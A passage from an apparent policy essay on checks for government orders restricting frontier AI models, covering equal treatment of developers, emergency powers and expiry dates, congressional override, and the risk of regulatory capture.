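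Frazier argues that the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike, so if Fable 5's cyber abilities justified the June order, other developers should have received letters too. Applying this principle in June would probably have led to several more orders or to none. But models with equal abilities may have very different safeguards, so they shouldn't always receive the same order.

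The law on economic emergencies shows why expiry dates matter. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president impose sanctions after declaring an emergency. According to the Brennan Center, these sanctions often last for years or even decades with little congressional oversight.

Courts have offered limited protection under the same Act. WilmerHale's *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority* (2025) notes that several courts have refused to decide whether a declared emergency is real. In a case about President Reagan's 1985 declaration on Nicaragua, a court said it lacked the resources and expertise to judge the threat. Lin's ruling shows that judges will sometimes scrutinize a claim of national security, but her final decision came six months after the designation. Judges could act faster and with more confidence if the statute specified exactly which facts an official had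 to prove.

The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a restriction on a model, whichever law the government used to impose it. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress generally can't cancel an official's action without sending the measure to the president, who can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In 2019, Trump used a veto to defeat an attempt to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Congress would have more control if very long orders expired unless it voted to extend them, although a gridlocked Congress might then let a justified order lapse.

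### A regulator that never acts

Every safeguard discussed so far protects developers from officials who act too readily. Officials may also fail to act because they have come to see the industry's interests as their own, which economists call regulatory capture.

AI regulators would be vulnerable to this because they depend on developers for information and expertise. The Brennan Center observes that the government must work with companies on safeguards while keeping enough leverage to slow or halt a release. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, doesn't want labs to write their own rules but accepts that regulators need the labs' technical input (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, 2026). Staff who hope to work for a developer later may also hesitate to upset it.

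The industry can block regulation before a regulator exists. An article in Just Security describes a strategy in which companies first oppose laws written for AI by saying that general laws are enough. When sued under those general laws, the companies argue that the laws were never designed for AI, and if both arguments succeed, no law applies.

An agency's funding can make capture worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of its revenue. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their type of licence. The office was lenient with Washington Mutual, which became the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office. An AI regulator funded equally by five developers would depend on each for 20% of its budget. Even if the law fixed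 the fees, the developers could lobby Congress to cut the budget.

Captured regulators are also hard to catch. A company and its customers will complain immediately about an unjustified stop, but if an official wrongly lets a model continue, nobody may notice until it causes harm. Drug regulators often face pressure to be cautious instead, because people blame them more for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. An AI official who had to intervene to stop a model would have less reason to be cautious, at least before the first disaster.

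Courts can rarely make a regulator act, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. But judges can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires. A law that required the regulator to answer a verifier's warning by a deadline could therefore let a state or an independent watchdog sue if no answer came.

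Automatic expiry can make a captured regulator more dangerous, because an official can end a justified order by letting the deadline pass. The law should require officials to sign a public statement of reasons before letting an order lapse if its restart conditions haven't been met.
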